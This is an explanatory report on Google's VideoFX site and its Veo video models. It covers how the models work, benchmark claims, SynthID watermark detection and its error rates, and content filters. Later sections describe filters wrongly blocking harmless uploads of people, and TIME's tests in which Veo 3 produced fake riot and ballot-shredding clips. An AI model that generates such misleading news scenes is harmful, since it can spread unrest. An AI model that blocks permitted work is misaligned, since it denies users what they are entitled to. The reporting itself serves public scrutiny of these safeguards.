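# VideoFX, Google Labs' first public tool for the Veo video model (2024–2025)

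## What was VideoFX, and what could it make?

VideoFX was an experimental website from Google Labs, the part of Google that releases unfinished AI tools to get early feedback. Users typed a description of a scene and received short video clips generated by Veo, a video model from Google's AI research lab, Google DeepMind. Google announced both the model and the website on 14 May 2024 at its yearly developer conference, Google I/O, and at first admitted only people in the United States who had joined a waitlist. In December 2024 it moved the site to a stronger model, Veo 2. In May 2025 it launched Flow, a subscription filmmaking tool, which it called "the evolution of VideoFX" in *Meet Flow*.

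VideoFX followed two other tools: ImageFX, which made still pictures and had opened in February 2024, and MusicFX, which made music. VideoFX launched in one country. The launch post by two Google Labs product managers, *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX* (Iljic and Yim, 2024), announced that the older tools would now reach 110 countries.

Veo was Google's answer to Sora, a video model that OpenAI had shown in February 2024 without releasing it. VentureBeat judged in *Google takes on OpenAI's Sora with stunning new generative AI video platform* that nothing had come close to Sora's realism until Veo. OpenAI did not release Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers until 9 December 2024, a week before Google added Veo 2 to VideoFX, so for most of that year outsiders had to judge both models largely by clips the companies had picked. The Indian newspaper The Hindu noted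 in May that few of Google's clips showed human faces or bodies clearly, and that some looked slightly over-edited.

### From a prompt to a clip

Users began with a text prompt, and Veo responded to filmmaking terms in it. *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, Google's May announcement of the model, gives "timelapse" and "aerial shots of a landscape" as examples. For Veo 2, *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* (van den Oord and Roman, 2024) adds lens terms. A user who wrote "18mm lens" could expect a wide-angle shot, and one who wrote "shallow depth of field" could expect a blurred background. The sample prompts in that announcement are each a paragraph long. One describes a beekeeper among pastel hives tilting a jar of honey to the light, then the camera moving up to a farmhouse with mint-green shutters, and it specifies the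 brand of film stock.

A single sentence was enough to generate video. After getting through the waitlist, the software developer Simon Willison entered a twelve-word prompt about a pelican and received four clips (*Veo 2*, 2024). Users could compare several versions of the same scene and keep the best.

VideoFX had a Storyboard mode for making videos longer than one shot. Iljic and Yim said users could work scene by scene and add music to the finished video. TestingCatalog's *Google’s Veo to debut with Storyboard Composer for creators* showed an early version of the interface, with a timeline for adding, shuffling and combining shots and a button that would apparently assemble the film. Video generation did not yet work, so the article could not show how well the mode performed. Iljic and Yim did not mention a way to keep a character or place the same from one shot to the next, which is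 the hard part of cutting separately generated clips together.

Veo could do more than Google promised for VideoFX. Google's product page for Veo, as quoted by VentureBeat, described editing existing footage by text command, such as adding kayaks to an aerial shot of a coastline. VentureBeat also listed image-to-video generation. The VideoFX launch post offered video from "just a text prompt".

A listing in the software directory SourceForge appears to preserve the VideoFX site's notice to users. In it, Google asked users to review videos before using them, since the clips might misrepresent people, among other things, and disclosed that it collected their interactions, the tool's outputs and their feedback. The company also mentioned SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which every clip carried.

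### How Veo turned text into video

Most of what Google has published about the method concerns Veo 2. The main sources are Google's short technical report, *Veo*, and its fact sheet, *Veo 2 Model Card*, which came out on 11 April 2025, about a month before VideoFX ended. Both describe a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model generates video by removing noise in steps, and a latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the video instead of on the pixels.

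The compression comes first because raw video contains so many pixels. An eight-second clip at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and cinema's usual 24 frames a second has about 177 million, each with its own colour values. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to shrink data and then restore it, turns the clip into a much smaller set of numbers. Veo's compressed representation covers time as well as space, so it describes continuous video rather than a set of unrelated stills. Google did not publish the compression ratio.

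Next comes training. Engineers take the compressed version of a real clip, mix random noise into it, and train a second network to take the noise out again. In the standard formulation of diffusion, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$z_t = a_t z + b_t \varepsilon$$

where $z$ is the compressed clip, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the mixture. At early steps $z_t$ is nearly the clean clip, and at late ones it is nearly all noise. The network sees $z_t$ and has to work out what the noise was. Veo's network is a transformer, the same broad type of architecture that underlies language models.

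To make a new video, the system starts from pure Gaussian noise. The network removes some of the noise, then repeats the process on the result until it has the compressed form of a clip. The autoencoder's decoder then expands this into frames. Because the compressed form spans time, the network can shape the beginning and end of a shot together. VentureBeat quoted Google crediting its "latent diffusion transformers" with keeping characters and objects in place from frame to frame.

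The prompt guides the removal of noise. According to Ultralytics, a computer-vision company, the rough diagram Google shared for the first Veo shows one encoder converting the text into numbers and another doing the same for any image. The combined result enters the diffusion model along with the noisy compressed video. The model learns which words go with which pictures from the captions in its training data, so those captions matter a good deal. For Veo 2, Google had several Gemini models write captions at different levels of detail. It also filtered out unsafe captions and personal information, and removed near-duplicate videos to make the model less likely to reproduce particular ones.

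Google disclosed much less about the first Veo, which VideoFX ran for its first seven months. It named seven earlier systems that the model built on. One was WALT, which Gupta, Yu and colleagues describe in *Photorealistic Video Generation with Diffusion Models* as a diffusion transformer that compresses images and videos into one shared latent space so that it can learn from both. Google DeepMind's web page *Veo 2* lists two of the WALT researchers, Agrim Gupta and José Lezama, among that model's main contributors. Veo therefore probably resembles WALT, but Google has not said which parts of WALT it kept.

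The May 2024 announcement gave no model size, description of the training data or test results. In the Fortune article *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora*, David Meyer (2024) recalled that Google had hinted that the first model's training set included YouTube videos. Google had not said what went into Veo 2 either. The model card published four months later describes the data only as "video and image data".

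### Announced and delivered

Google introduced the first Veo as a model for 1080p video that could "go beyond a minute". Tom's Guide pointed out in *Google Veo unveiled* that Google did not say how far beyond. These figures were for the model, and Iljic and Yim gave neither a clip length nor a resolution for the VideoFX website. The SourceForge listing repeats the 1080p figure, but as a property of Veo. The clip length and resolution available to VideoFX users between May and December 2024 are undocumented.

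For Veo 2 the difference between model and website is on record. Van den Oord and Roman wrote of resolutions "up to 4K" and of clips "extended to minutes in length". A Google spokesperson told Meyer that 4K clips ran for eight seconds by default, and that two minutes or more was possible. But VideoFX stopped at 720p, Meyer reported, and TechTarget, in *Google's Veo 2 is technically advanced, but concerns remain*, put its limit at eight seconds. (TechTarget wrote that the tool was "still" limited in this way, which may mean that the same ceiling had applied under the first Veo. It is thin evidence.)

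VideoFX's 720p frames had one ninth of the pixels of a 4K frame, and its eight-second clips were one fifteenth as long as a two-minute video. When Google presented Veo 2, it conceded that low resolution was fine for phones but argued that "creators want to see their work shine on the big screen", yet it limited the creators it admitted to VideoFX to 720p.

It also changes the comparison with Sora. Meyer claimed in his headline that Veo 2 trounced Sora, based on its 4K resolution, but by his own figures the version of Sora available to subscribers produced video at up to 1080p and up to 20 seconds long, both more than VideoFX offered. Paying users of Google's Gemini app were also limited to eight seconds at 720p when they got Veo 2 in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google adds AI video generation to Gemini app and Whisk experiment*. Google did not explain the limit in its announcements.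 Computing costs are the most obvious possible explanation.

### How good were the clips?

Google claimed that Veo 2 had a better grasp of physics and human movement than its predecessor, and that it less often added unwanted details such as extra fingers. Google DeepMind said the model still could not reliably keep everything consistent in complex scenes or during complex motion. In the technical report, Google added that Veo 2 was poor at rendering text, that small errors often made its videos recognizable as fake, and that it tended to produce cinematic footage, with cuts and dramatic camera angles, even where plain footage would have been enough.

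To support its claim to lead the field, Google compared Veo 2 with other models on MovieGenBench, Meta's set of 1,003 prompts for testing video models. Human raters watched two models' videos for the same prompt and gave their preference. They preferred Veo 2 to Sora Turbo, the version of Sora that OpenAI had just released, in 59% of cases, and Sora Turbo in 27%. *Google's Veo 2 outperforms OpenAI's Sora Turbo in head-to-head AI video generation*, an article in The Decoder, describes a "no preference" category in Google's chart, which would account for the remaining 14%. Veo 2 won a little over two thirds of the comparisons without those cases. The result was closer against Kling 1.5, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Meyer reported that raters chose Veo 2 slightly less than half the time, which could still be a lead if ties are excluded. Veo 2 did about as well on following the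 prompts as it did on overall preference.

With one verdict for each of about a thousand prompts, the margin of error on the 59% Sora result would be about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The test's design is a better reason for caution. Google chose the rivals, ran the comparison and published the outcome, and its model card does not say how many raters it used or how it recruited them. The clips also differed in length. Veo 2's lasted eight seconds, Meta's ten and everyone else's five, and the raters watched each one in full. People may prefer longer clips, which would have given Veo 2 an advantage over Sora and Kling unrelated to quality. But longer clips also leave more time for something to go wrong, and Veo 2 beat Meta's model even though Meta's clips were longer, so length cannot explain all the results. Google could have removed the effect of length by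 trimming every clip to five seconds.

The raters judged all the videos at 720p, which makes the test more relevant to VideoFX, because the website's users also received 720p video rather than 4K. The models also ranked in the same order outside Google. In February 2025 the Japanese computer-graphics magazine CGWORLD (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, had put Veo 2 first in its video ranking, ahead of Kling 1.5 Pro and Sora. That ranking uses Elo scores, which rate each model by its wins and losses in head-to-head votes.

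A preference score measures which of two videos people liked better, but both may have failed to show what the prompt asked for. Willison's test is tiny, but it does show whether the clips matched the prompt. He asked for "A pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path overlooking a harbor", a scene so unusual that the model is unlikely to have copied it from stock footage. Two of the four clips showed a pelican riding a bicycle. In another, the bird ran along the road without a bicycle, and in the last it perched on one that wasn't moving. One of the pelicans also had a strange sort of cycling helmet that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

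Willison had given Sora the same prompt a week earlier. Willison (2024) wrote in *Sora* that the pelican in the clip he posted changed shape halfway through and rode off in the opposite direction. He did not hold this much against Sora, because OpenAI had designed it for editing and remixing clips rather than for getting a usable one from the first prompt. VideoFX dealt with the same unreliability by returning four clips at once. If each clip had a 50% chance of matching the prompt, independently of the others, a user would get at least one good clip about 94% of the time. The 50% is only an assumption, because one prompt about a pelican cannot establish the real rate, and Google published no figure for how often a single Veo 2 clip matched its prompt.

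## How were VideoFX clips watermarked, and what can the watermark prove?

Every VideoFX clip carries SynthID, an invisible watermark made of small changes to the pixels that a matching detector can find. Google announced SynthID for video on the same day as VideoFX. According to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), the watermark goes into every frame. The company conceded that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content.

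Google did not describe the technique in detail until October 2025, five months after Flow replaced VideoFX, when it published *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The paper focuses on how Google marks AI-generated still images, but by then the company had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames. The 2024 post also described the video technique as inspired by the image one, and Sven Gowal led the work on both. The paper is therefore the best available guide to the mark in VideoFX clips, although Google has not disclosed which version of SynthID the site used.

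### How the mark gets into the picture

SynthID adds its watermark after the model has generated a frame. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the frame's pixel values. Another, the decoder, can later score how likely a copy of the frame is to contain the watermark, without needing the original frame or the prompt.

Some other methods add a watermark while the model is generating the picture, and can do so without reducing its quality. Google accepted a small loss of quality so that its watermark would not depend on any particular model. The same encoder and decoder can work with every image or video model the company builds, so the move to Veo 2 would not in itself have required a new watermark.

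Engineers train the encoder and decoder together. They have the encoder mark one copy of a picture, leave another copy alone, and alter both at random, for example by cropping or compressing them. The decoder has to tell which copy has the mark, and its mistakes drive adjustments to both networks. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

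Here $x$ is a picture, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $\tau$ a random alteration, $\ell$ a penalty for wrong answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over many pictures and alterations. The first term penalizes failing to detect the mark in a marked picture, and the second penalizes detecting a mark in an unmarked one. The final condition limits visible change by requiring that $d$, which measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, not exceed $\epsilon$. Without this limit, the encoder could succeed by stamping a large logo on every picture.

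The mark can also hold a message, called the payload. In SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies, the payload is 136 bits long, enough for about $9 \times 10^{40}$ different messages. The payload could record which model or which customer's system made a picture. Google has not disclosed what payload, if any, VideoFX clips carried.

A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover from a damaged picture. Pictures with little detail, such as logos and smooth gradients, are especially difficult to watermark because even small changes are visible. Gowal and colleagues mention leaving nearly uniform images unmarked as one option. Google announced no such exception for VideoFX.

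The team first tested whether its own members could see the watermark. They compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Outside raters then did a task closer to ordinary viewing, in which they saw one version at a time and looked for flaws.

### How often the detector was right

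A detector's true positive rate is the share of marked items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags. The decoder produces a score, so engineers have to choose a threshold for reporting a watermark. A lower threshold catches more marked items but also causes more false alarms. Gowal and colleagues set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the harshest alterations, and then measured the true positive rate.

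They tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, using 30 kinds of alteration that people can easily make on a phone or in a social media app, including rotations, crops, colour filters, compression and text overlays. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each alteration was chosen at random, and 99.72% at the most severe settings. Combinations of alterations were the hardest case, with 98.06% of the marks detected at the most severe settings. The best competing system overall, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 90.62% at random strengths and 83.37% at the most severe settings.

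The message carried by the watermark was more fragile than the watermark itself. At the harshest settings, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly, which means an average of two or three wrong bits in a 136-bit message. A system that relied on the message would need some redundancy.

These are good results, but Google chose the alterations and trains SynthID on a wide range of them, which could give SynthID an advantage over systems whose developers prepared for different ones. More importantly for VideoFX, the results are for still images and for a variant that Google tested after the site closed.

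Google has published no comparable detection rates for SynthID on video. Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, a web page from VideoFX's time, claimed that the mark survives cropping, filters, lossy compression, and changes to colour or frame rate. It gave no figures, and the compression it mentioned was the kind used for JPEG images.

Video codecs such as H.264 save space partly by storing frames as differences from their neighbours. They also discard fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, which is the kind of detail an invisible watermark depends on. *COVER* (2026), a paper proposing a different watermark, identifies codec compression as a remaining gap in the field and notes that almost every real video goes through it. *SKeDA* (2026), which proposes another watermark, reports that the decoder for Meta's Video Seal read 99.94% of the payload bits correctly under the lightest H.264 compression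 and 74.65% under the heaviest. Guessing would give 50%. SynthID-O beat Video Seal in Google's image tests and may well cope better with codecs too, but image tests cannot establish that.

The false positive rate for single pictures doesn't apply to video either. Suppose a detector checked each of the 192 frames in an unmarked eight-second clip separately, with a 0.1% chance of error on each, and flagged the clip if any frame looked marked. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 17% of clips. A sensible detector would combine the evidence from all the frames, and could then be more accurate on a video than on a single picture. Accuracy on a whole clip depends on how the detector combines the frames, which Google has not described.

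### What a positive result proves

Even with the image rates, the meaning of a positive result depends on how common marked items are among those that people check. If 1,000 of a million checked items carry the mark, a detector with a true positive rate of 99.98% flags practically all 1,000. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 unmarked items, or 999, so about half of the roughly 2,000 positive results are wrong.

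In general, if $\pi$ is the share of items that carry the mark, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged item really is marked is

$$P(\text{marked}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 0.001, and the detector is right 50% of the time when it flags a clip. If a journalist checks only clips that already look suspicious, and half of them carry the mark, the same detector's flags are right 99.9% of the time. Wrong flags are therefore mostly a problem for automatic scanning of everything on a platform, a use that Gowal and colleagues expect to grow.

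A stricter threshold also helps. With one false alarm per 100,000 unmarked items, the million-item example would produce about ten false alarms, and 99% of flags would be correct if the detector still caught nearly all the marked items. Google may run its public detector at such a setting. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reported that Google describes false alarms as very rare but gives no accuracy rates in its documentation. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, wrote that the presence of a mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. That may be true for a single suspicious clip, but nobody outside Google can check it without the false positive rate.

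Finding the mark also doesn't show how someone made the video. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) describes a sample result from Google, which states that Google AI made or edited the file. A person could have filmed most of it and used AI for one small change. The result, as Constantin describes it, also doesn't distinguish VideoFX from Google's other tools. A real video could also carry a forged mark, added to make people dismiss it as fake. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a main threat, and they train the encoder to tie each mark to its picture so that the mark is harder to transfer.

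### What a missing mark means

In the million-item example, the detector does not flag about 998,000 items, and on average fewer than one of them has the mark. A negative result is therefore very strong evidence that a file has no readable SynthID mark. It is much weaker evidence that a camera recorded the scene, because most video generators in VideoFX's time did not use SynthID. According to Constantin, OpenAI adopted it only in May 2026, so a Sora clip from December 2024 would probably test negative.

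A detector could also miss the watermark in a VideoFX clip if heavy compression or repeated editing had damaged the mark. People can remove watermarks deliberately too, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

Google's guidance is inconsistent about what it means when no SynthID mark is found. In *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, Google tells users that if the app finds no mark, Google AI did not create or edit the file. Further down the page, it warns that many alterations may make the mark undetectable. The warning is right, so failing to find a mark does not rule out Google AI. The guidance for Google's separate detector website is more careful. Rijo reports that "not detected" there means only that the software found no confident signal, and that Google advises users to gather other evidence before deciding.

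### Who could check a clip?

While VideoFX was running, people outside Google apparently had no tool to check whether its videos contained a watermark. Google DeepMind wrote on its SynthID page that the technology could scan individual video frames, but the only check it offered ordinary users was "About this image", a feature of Google Search and Chrome for still pictures.

In *SynthID Detector*, Kohli (2025) announced the first dedicated tool for detecting the watermark on 20 May 2025, the month Flow replaced VideoFX. The tool was a website where people could upload a file and see which parts contained the mark. Google gave early testers access and opened a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Kohli added in a footnote that video detection would arrive "in the coming weeks", so even the testers could not check a VideoFX clip on the first day. In *Google's SynthID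 is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, published in June, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) pointed out that the tool mainly worked for content from Google's own services.

Google instead let the public check videos through the Gemini app, starting on 18 December 2025, according to PPC Land. This was 19 months after the first watermarked VideoFX clips. Users can upload a video of up to 90 seconds and 100 MB and ask whether Google's AI made it. An eight-second VideoFX clip is well within those limits. The app reports separately on picture and sound and indicates which segments contain a watermark.

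Gowal and colleagues give a reason to expect the check to work on clips that old. Google cannot change the mark on a video already in circulation, so they say their detectors have to keep recognizing earlier versions of the mark. They can update the decoder at any time, but a weakness in an old encoder stays with every clip it marked. Google has not published detection rates for clips from 2024.

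Using a chatbot to check for the watermark introduced other errors. The Intercept (2026) reported in January that Gemini had given inconsistent answers about SynthID in a single image. In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini confused SynthID results within the same chat. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed this, and Lead Stories' own testing appeared to confirm it. Such errors can occur even when the watermark and its detector both work, because the chatbot can misreport the result.

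Google opened the detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, more than sixteen months after the first testers got access. Kohli (2026) presented it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a standalone way to check for content from Google and its partners. It accepts three video formats and recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Rijo reports that Google limits daily use and forbids automated bulk checking. The site therefore suits someone with a doubtful clip better than a researcher who wants to measure the error rate.

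### Metadata and visible labels

A file can also carry a cryptographically signed record of its origin. The common standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and products usually call them Content Credentials. C2PA metadata can identify the company that signed the record, list edits and state whether someone used AI, which is far more information than SynthID's public result provides. The signature lets software detect tampering with the record.

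C2PA metadata is vulnerable because it is attached to the file and is not part of the picture. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident and is trivial to remove. For example, a screen recording of a clip does not copy the metadata, but a watermark in the pixels may survive. The two methods therefore work best together. In its May 2024 watermarking announcement, Google promised only SynthID for VideoFX and did not mention C2PA metadata.

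Neither method helps viewers who have no reason to run a check. They would need a visible label, which VideoFX clips probably lacked. Google said in *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (30 May 2025) that it was adding a visible watermark to videos "as an additional step", which implies that it had not done so before. Flow had already replaced VideoFX by then.

The new rule did not apply to subscribers to Google's more expensive Ultra plan. According to Google's *Flow Help Centre*, their videos would carry only the invisible mark, while Pro subscribers' videos would also carry a visible one. This is practical for filmmakers, who may not want a logo on finished work. But viewers need to know that a video is artificial regardless of how much its maker pays, and Ultra subscribers had the fullest access to Veo 3, Google's newest video model.

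In August 2026 Google replaced that distinction with a setting that let Gemini and Flow users turn off visible marks, except where the law requires them. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* lists India, South Korea and Vietnam as countries where Flow applies the marks automatically. Google promised in a post quoted by Android Authority that SynthID and C2PA metadata would remain in the files. If a user turns the visible mark off, viewers in other countries can again find the remaining signal only if they already suspect the video and check it.

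## What did VideoFX refuse to make, and how well was that tested?

To prevent some clips from being made, Google filtered Veo's training data, set rules for users, and ran automatic checks on prompts and finished videos. No list of the requests VideoFX refused appears to survive, so the details have to come from Google's documents on Veo and, with more caution, from the rules for its other video products.

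### Filtering the training data

For Veo 2, Google screened the training videos for several types of safety risk, but did not disclose how much footage it removed. A model trained on little footage of something usually generates it badly, so screening makes some forbidden content harder to produce, whatever the user writes. It does much less against misleading content, because a model trained on harmless footage of crowds, fires and temples can combine them into a misleading scene.

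Google guarded against copying in Veo 2 by removing near-duplicate videos. For the first Veo, Google apparently checked every finished clip for memorization, meaning close reproduction of training footage, according to Ultralytics.

### The rules for users

VideoFX users almost certainly had to follow Google's general rules for generative AI, which cover every service that refers to them. The version in force when the site opened, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), banned content that promoted child sexual abuse, terrorism, hatred, violence or self-harm, along with pornography and fraud. It also barred users from impersonating a real person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and from trying to bypass the safety filters.

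Google revised the rules on 17 December 2024, the day after Veo 2 reached VideoFX. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) explicitly bans non-consensual intimate imagery and misleading claims about democratic processes. The election clause mostly spelled out an existing ban, since the older rules already prohibited content intended to misinform. In 2023 Google had exempted scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work only from the ban on sexual content, but under the new policy it could make such exceptions to any rule, or allow content whose substantial public benefits outweighed the harm.

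Several of these rules depend on the user's intent, which software cannot reliably infer from a prompt. A director making a drama about a riot and someone planning to pass off a fake riot as news could type the same prompt and get the same clip, and the deception may come only when a caption is added later.

Google can also act against users after they have made something. In a help page titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it uses automated systems and human review to detect misuse. Its current Labs FAQ warns that it may suspend accounts for repeated violations. The FAQ now covers only a newer tool, Project Genie, so VideoFX users may have seen different wording.

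### Checks on prompts and finished clips

AI Singapore's *Introducing Veo and Imagen 3 generative AI tools* (2024), a repost of Google's May announcement, mentions safety tests, filters and guardrails but does not explain how they worked. Google later said it had tested Veo 2 with filters on both prompts and outputs.

A prompt filter avoids generating clips that Google would then have to block, but it can miss an innocent request that produces a bad clip. In Google's example, a user asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore. A filter on the finished clip might catch that. Google designed Veo to follow prompts as closely as possible, reasoning that a model that refused everything would break no rules but would be useless, so most refusals probably came from the filters.

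Google Cloud, which offers Veo to developers, says in its documentation that customers get an error message when a filter blocks a request. The message may include a support code for the type of violation, such as violence, hate, sexual content or third-party content. If a customer receives fewer videos than requested, the output filter has blocked some of them. If VideoFX worked the same way, a user who got three clips instead of four would have had one blocked, but no surviving VideoFX documentation confirms this.

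### People, children and uploaded pictures

VideoFX evidently made videos of people, because the notice in the SourceForge listing asked users to create videos responsibly, "especially when generating videos of people". Its rules on children, public figures and uploaded pictures do not appear to survive. It may not have needed rules for uploads, since Iljic and Yim described a tool that worked from text alone.

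Google's other products had different limits:

- **Google Cloud** rejects requests for videos of children unless the developer has both Google's approval and the right setting switched on. It also restricts photorealistic depictions of prominent people.
- **Flow** has what Google calls "precautions to protect minors", and may refuse some prompts. It did not exclude children completely, because a June 2025 update mentioned that Flow muted their speech.
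- **The Gemini app** does not let users turn photos of celebrities, politicians or other public figures into videos, according to Quartz's *Gemini AI’s new trick*. But when the writer of Tom's Guide's *You can now use Google's AI to make videos from text* asked Veo 2 in Gemini for children on a playground, the app apparently produced a clip.

These differences make it risky to infer VideoFX's rules from any of the other products, even those that used the same model.

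### Google's safety tests

Google published safety results for Veo 2 in its model card and technical report. The card came out almost four months after VideoFX users got Veo 2. Google appears to have published no safety results for the first Veo.

Google tested Veo 2 in four ways. During development, engineers used prompts designed to provoke violent, hateful or sexual videos, and an automatic classifier checked the results. The classifier considered text and video together, because each can be harmless alone but harmful in combination. Google's example is the caption "image of a pig" on a video of someone from a marginalized group. A separate team then ran what Google calls assurance evaluations, using prompts that the developers had not trained or tested on. The results informed the decision to release the model. Specialist staff and recruited participants also did red teaming, attacking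 the system to find its weaknesses. Finally, Google paid a small number of outside groups to test Veo 2 with their own methods.

The assurance team found "low violation rates" in every content category with the filters on. Google gave no figures for those rates, and did not say how many prompts the team used or what counted as low. The actual rate matters because a user can try again. If a fraction $p$ of forbidden requests gets through, and a user makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

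$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A "low" chance of success per attempt, $p$, could mean 1% or 0.01%. At 1%, a user who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. At 0.01%, that falls to about 1%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, because a filter that blocks one wording may block similar ones and a determined user learns from each refusal.

Google also tested Veo 2 with its recommended filters, which may not have matched the ones on VideoFX. It runs further safety reviews for each product, but has apparently not published one for VideoFX. Google says the outside groups began testing before "general access", but VideoFX was a limited preview, so its users may have had Veo 2 before those groups did. Google did not publish the groups' findings, and acknowledged that testing in some areas was only "high-level".

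Google was most concerned about Veo 2's ability to make deepfakes from a picture. The results could be "quite good", although they were worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools and harder to control, especially for speech. Google suggested that SynthID could partly mitigate the problem. It had tested picture inputs less systematically than text, using exploratory red teaming instead of a set of adversarial prompts, because it understood the possible harms less well. The deepfake finding matters for VideoFX mainly if the site accepted uploaded pictures, which neither the launch post nor the December announcement by van den Oord and Roman mentions.

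A user could fabricate news footage without uploading a picture. Google judged Veo 2 too weak in chemistry, biology and physics to help anyone build a weapon, but thought it might be good at faking videos of weapons in use or in transport. Such videos could look plausible to non-experts and cause disruption, though Google expected experts to debunk them easily. But during breaking news, a fake may spread widely before an expert examines it.

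Google also tested Veo 2 for bias by generating 16 videos for each of 140 professions and classifying the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. It did not publish the breakdown. In a similar test of Veo 3, it found a skew towards lighter skin when the prompt did not specify race.

Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 23 May, three days after the model's launch. Google wrote that testers had found policy violations and potential abuse, and that it had mitigated "specific issues" before launch. It no longer reported low violation rates. Google had also made its tests of image inputs more systematic and added deepfakes to the content categories it checked, so this change does not necessarily mean that Veo 3 was less safe than Veo 2.

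### Harmless pictures blocked

Some users found Google's filters too strict. Ganesh_R complained on the company's developer forum that Veo 2 was blocking pictures of people (*Any chance Veo2 lifting restrictions on using human images?*). Another user had the same trouble with pictures that contained no nudity or sexual content. A Google representative replied that there was a problem with image prompts, and later said it was fixed and that Veo 2 now refused only uploads showing children.

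A user in Spain who was trying Veo 2 in Google AI Studio, Google's site for developers to experiment with its models, was told that pictures of people were "not permitted for video generation in your country". Google staff confirmed that there were regional limits. Ganesh_R then reported that blocking was inconsistent in the Asia-Pacific region too. Some of these refusals were therefore deliberate policy and others seem to have been faults, but users could not always tell which.

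A forum thread cannot show how common wrongful blocking was, because people whose pictures worked had little reason to post. The complaints were also about uploaded pictures, so they are weak evidence about VideoFX, which Google presented as working from text. Filters could also block text prompts. Android Authority warned that Gemini might reject a Veo 2 prompt for breaking its content policy, and the user would then have to reword it. The same may have happened to VideoFX users, but there is no good evidence of how often.

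### False news scenes allowed

TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025), published in June, reported the opposite problem in Veo 3, the model that launched alongside Flow. When TIME's journalists prompted it for inflammatory scenes, Veo 3 produced clips of a mob in Pakistan burning down a Hindu temple, scientists in China holding a bat in a laboratory, and an election worker shredding ballots. Every video had noticeable errors, but several experts TIME consulted thought that such clips could contribute to unrest or violence if shared with a misleading caption during breaking news.

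TIME based one test on a real event. Days after Veo 3's release, a car drove into a crowd in Liverpool, England, and to head off racist rumours, police quickly announced that the driver was white. TIME asked for a video of the aftermath of a crash in Liverpool, with police arresting a driver with brown skin, and received one.

Veo 3 did refuse many other prompts, especially about migrants or violence. It generally would not show recognizable public figures, including Donald Trump and Elon Musk, and it rejected a request for a video of Anthony Fauci, the former US government infectious-disease expert, calling COVID a hoax. It also refused to show a fictional hurricane, on the grounds that viewers might think it was real and panic. That concern applies at least as strongly to a burning temple. In another test, Veo 3 generated a video of a man wearing a rainbow badge feeding ballots into a shredder,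 and the system named the file "Election Fraud Video". The name suggests that some part of the software had identified what the scene depicted, but the filters did not block it.

TIME did not report how many prompts it tried or what share succeeded, so its results show that these videos were possible but do not establish a failure rate. Google's phrase "low violation rates" does not establish one either.

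In its reply to TIME, Google pointed to its policies for protecting users and said that Veo 3 videos had always carried SynthID. It also said it would add a visible watermark, which TIME found small and easy to crop out. The mark could still help when nobody removed it. In its fact-check *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, the Australian news agency AAP cited the Veo 3 mark as one sign that a supposed Israeli protest video on Instagram was fake.

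TIME did not test VideoFX, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of it. Its models were also less capable than Veo 3, which Google's *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* presents as better than Veo 2 in quality and as the first Veo model with sound. So VideoFX could not have generated the screams that TIME requested for its Liverpool video, or the spoken dialogue in the fake news broadcasts that Veo 3 users posted online.

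But a silent clip of a burning temple or a ballot shredder could still mislead people, and someone could add sound with other software. TIME's results also weaken one of Google's reasons for thinking that Veo 2 posed little risk, which was that the model's bad lettering, small visual errors and tendency toward dramatic camera work made realistic coercive videos difficult to produce. Google repeated this argument almost word for word for Veo 3, and TIME still got provocative scenes with minimal prompting. Veo 2 might have produced cruder versions of those scenes, depending on its filters, which Google has not described.

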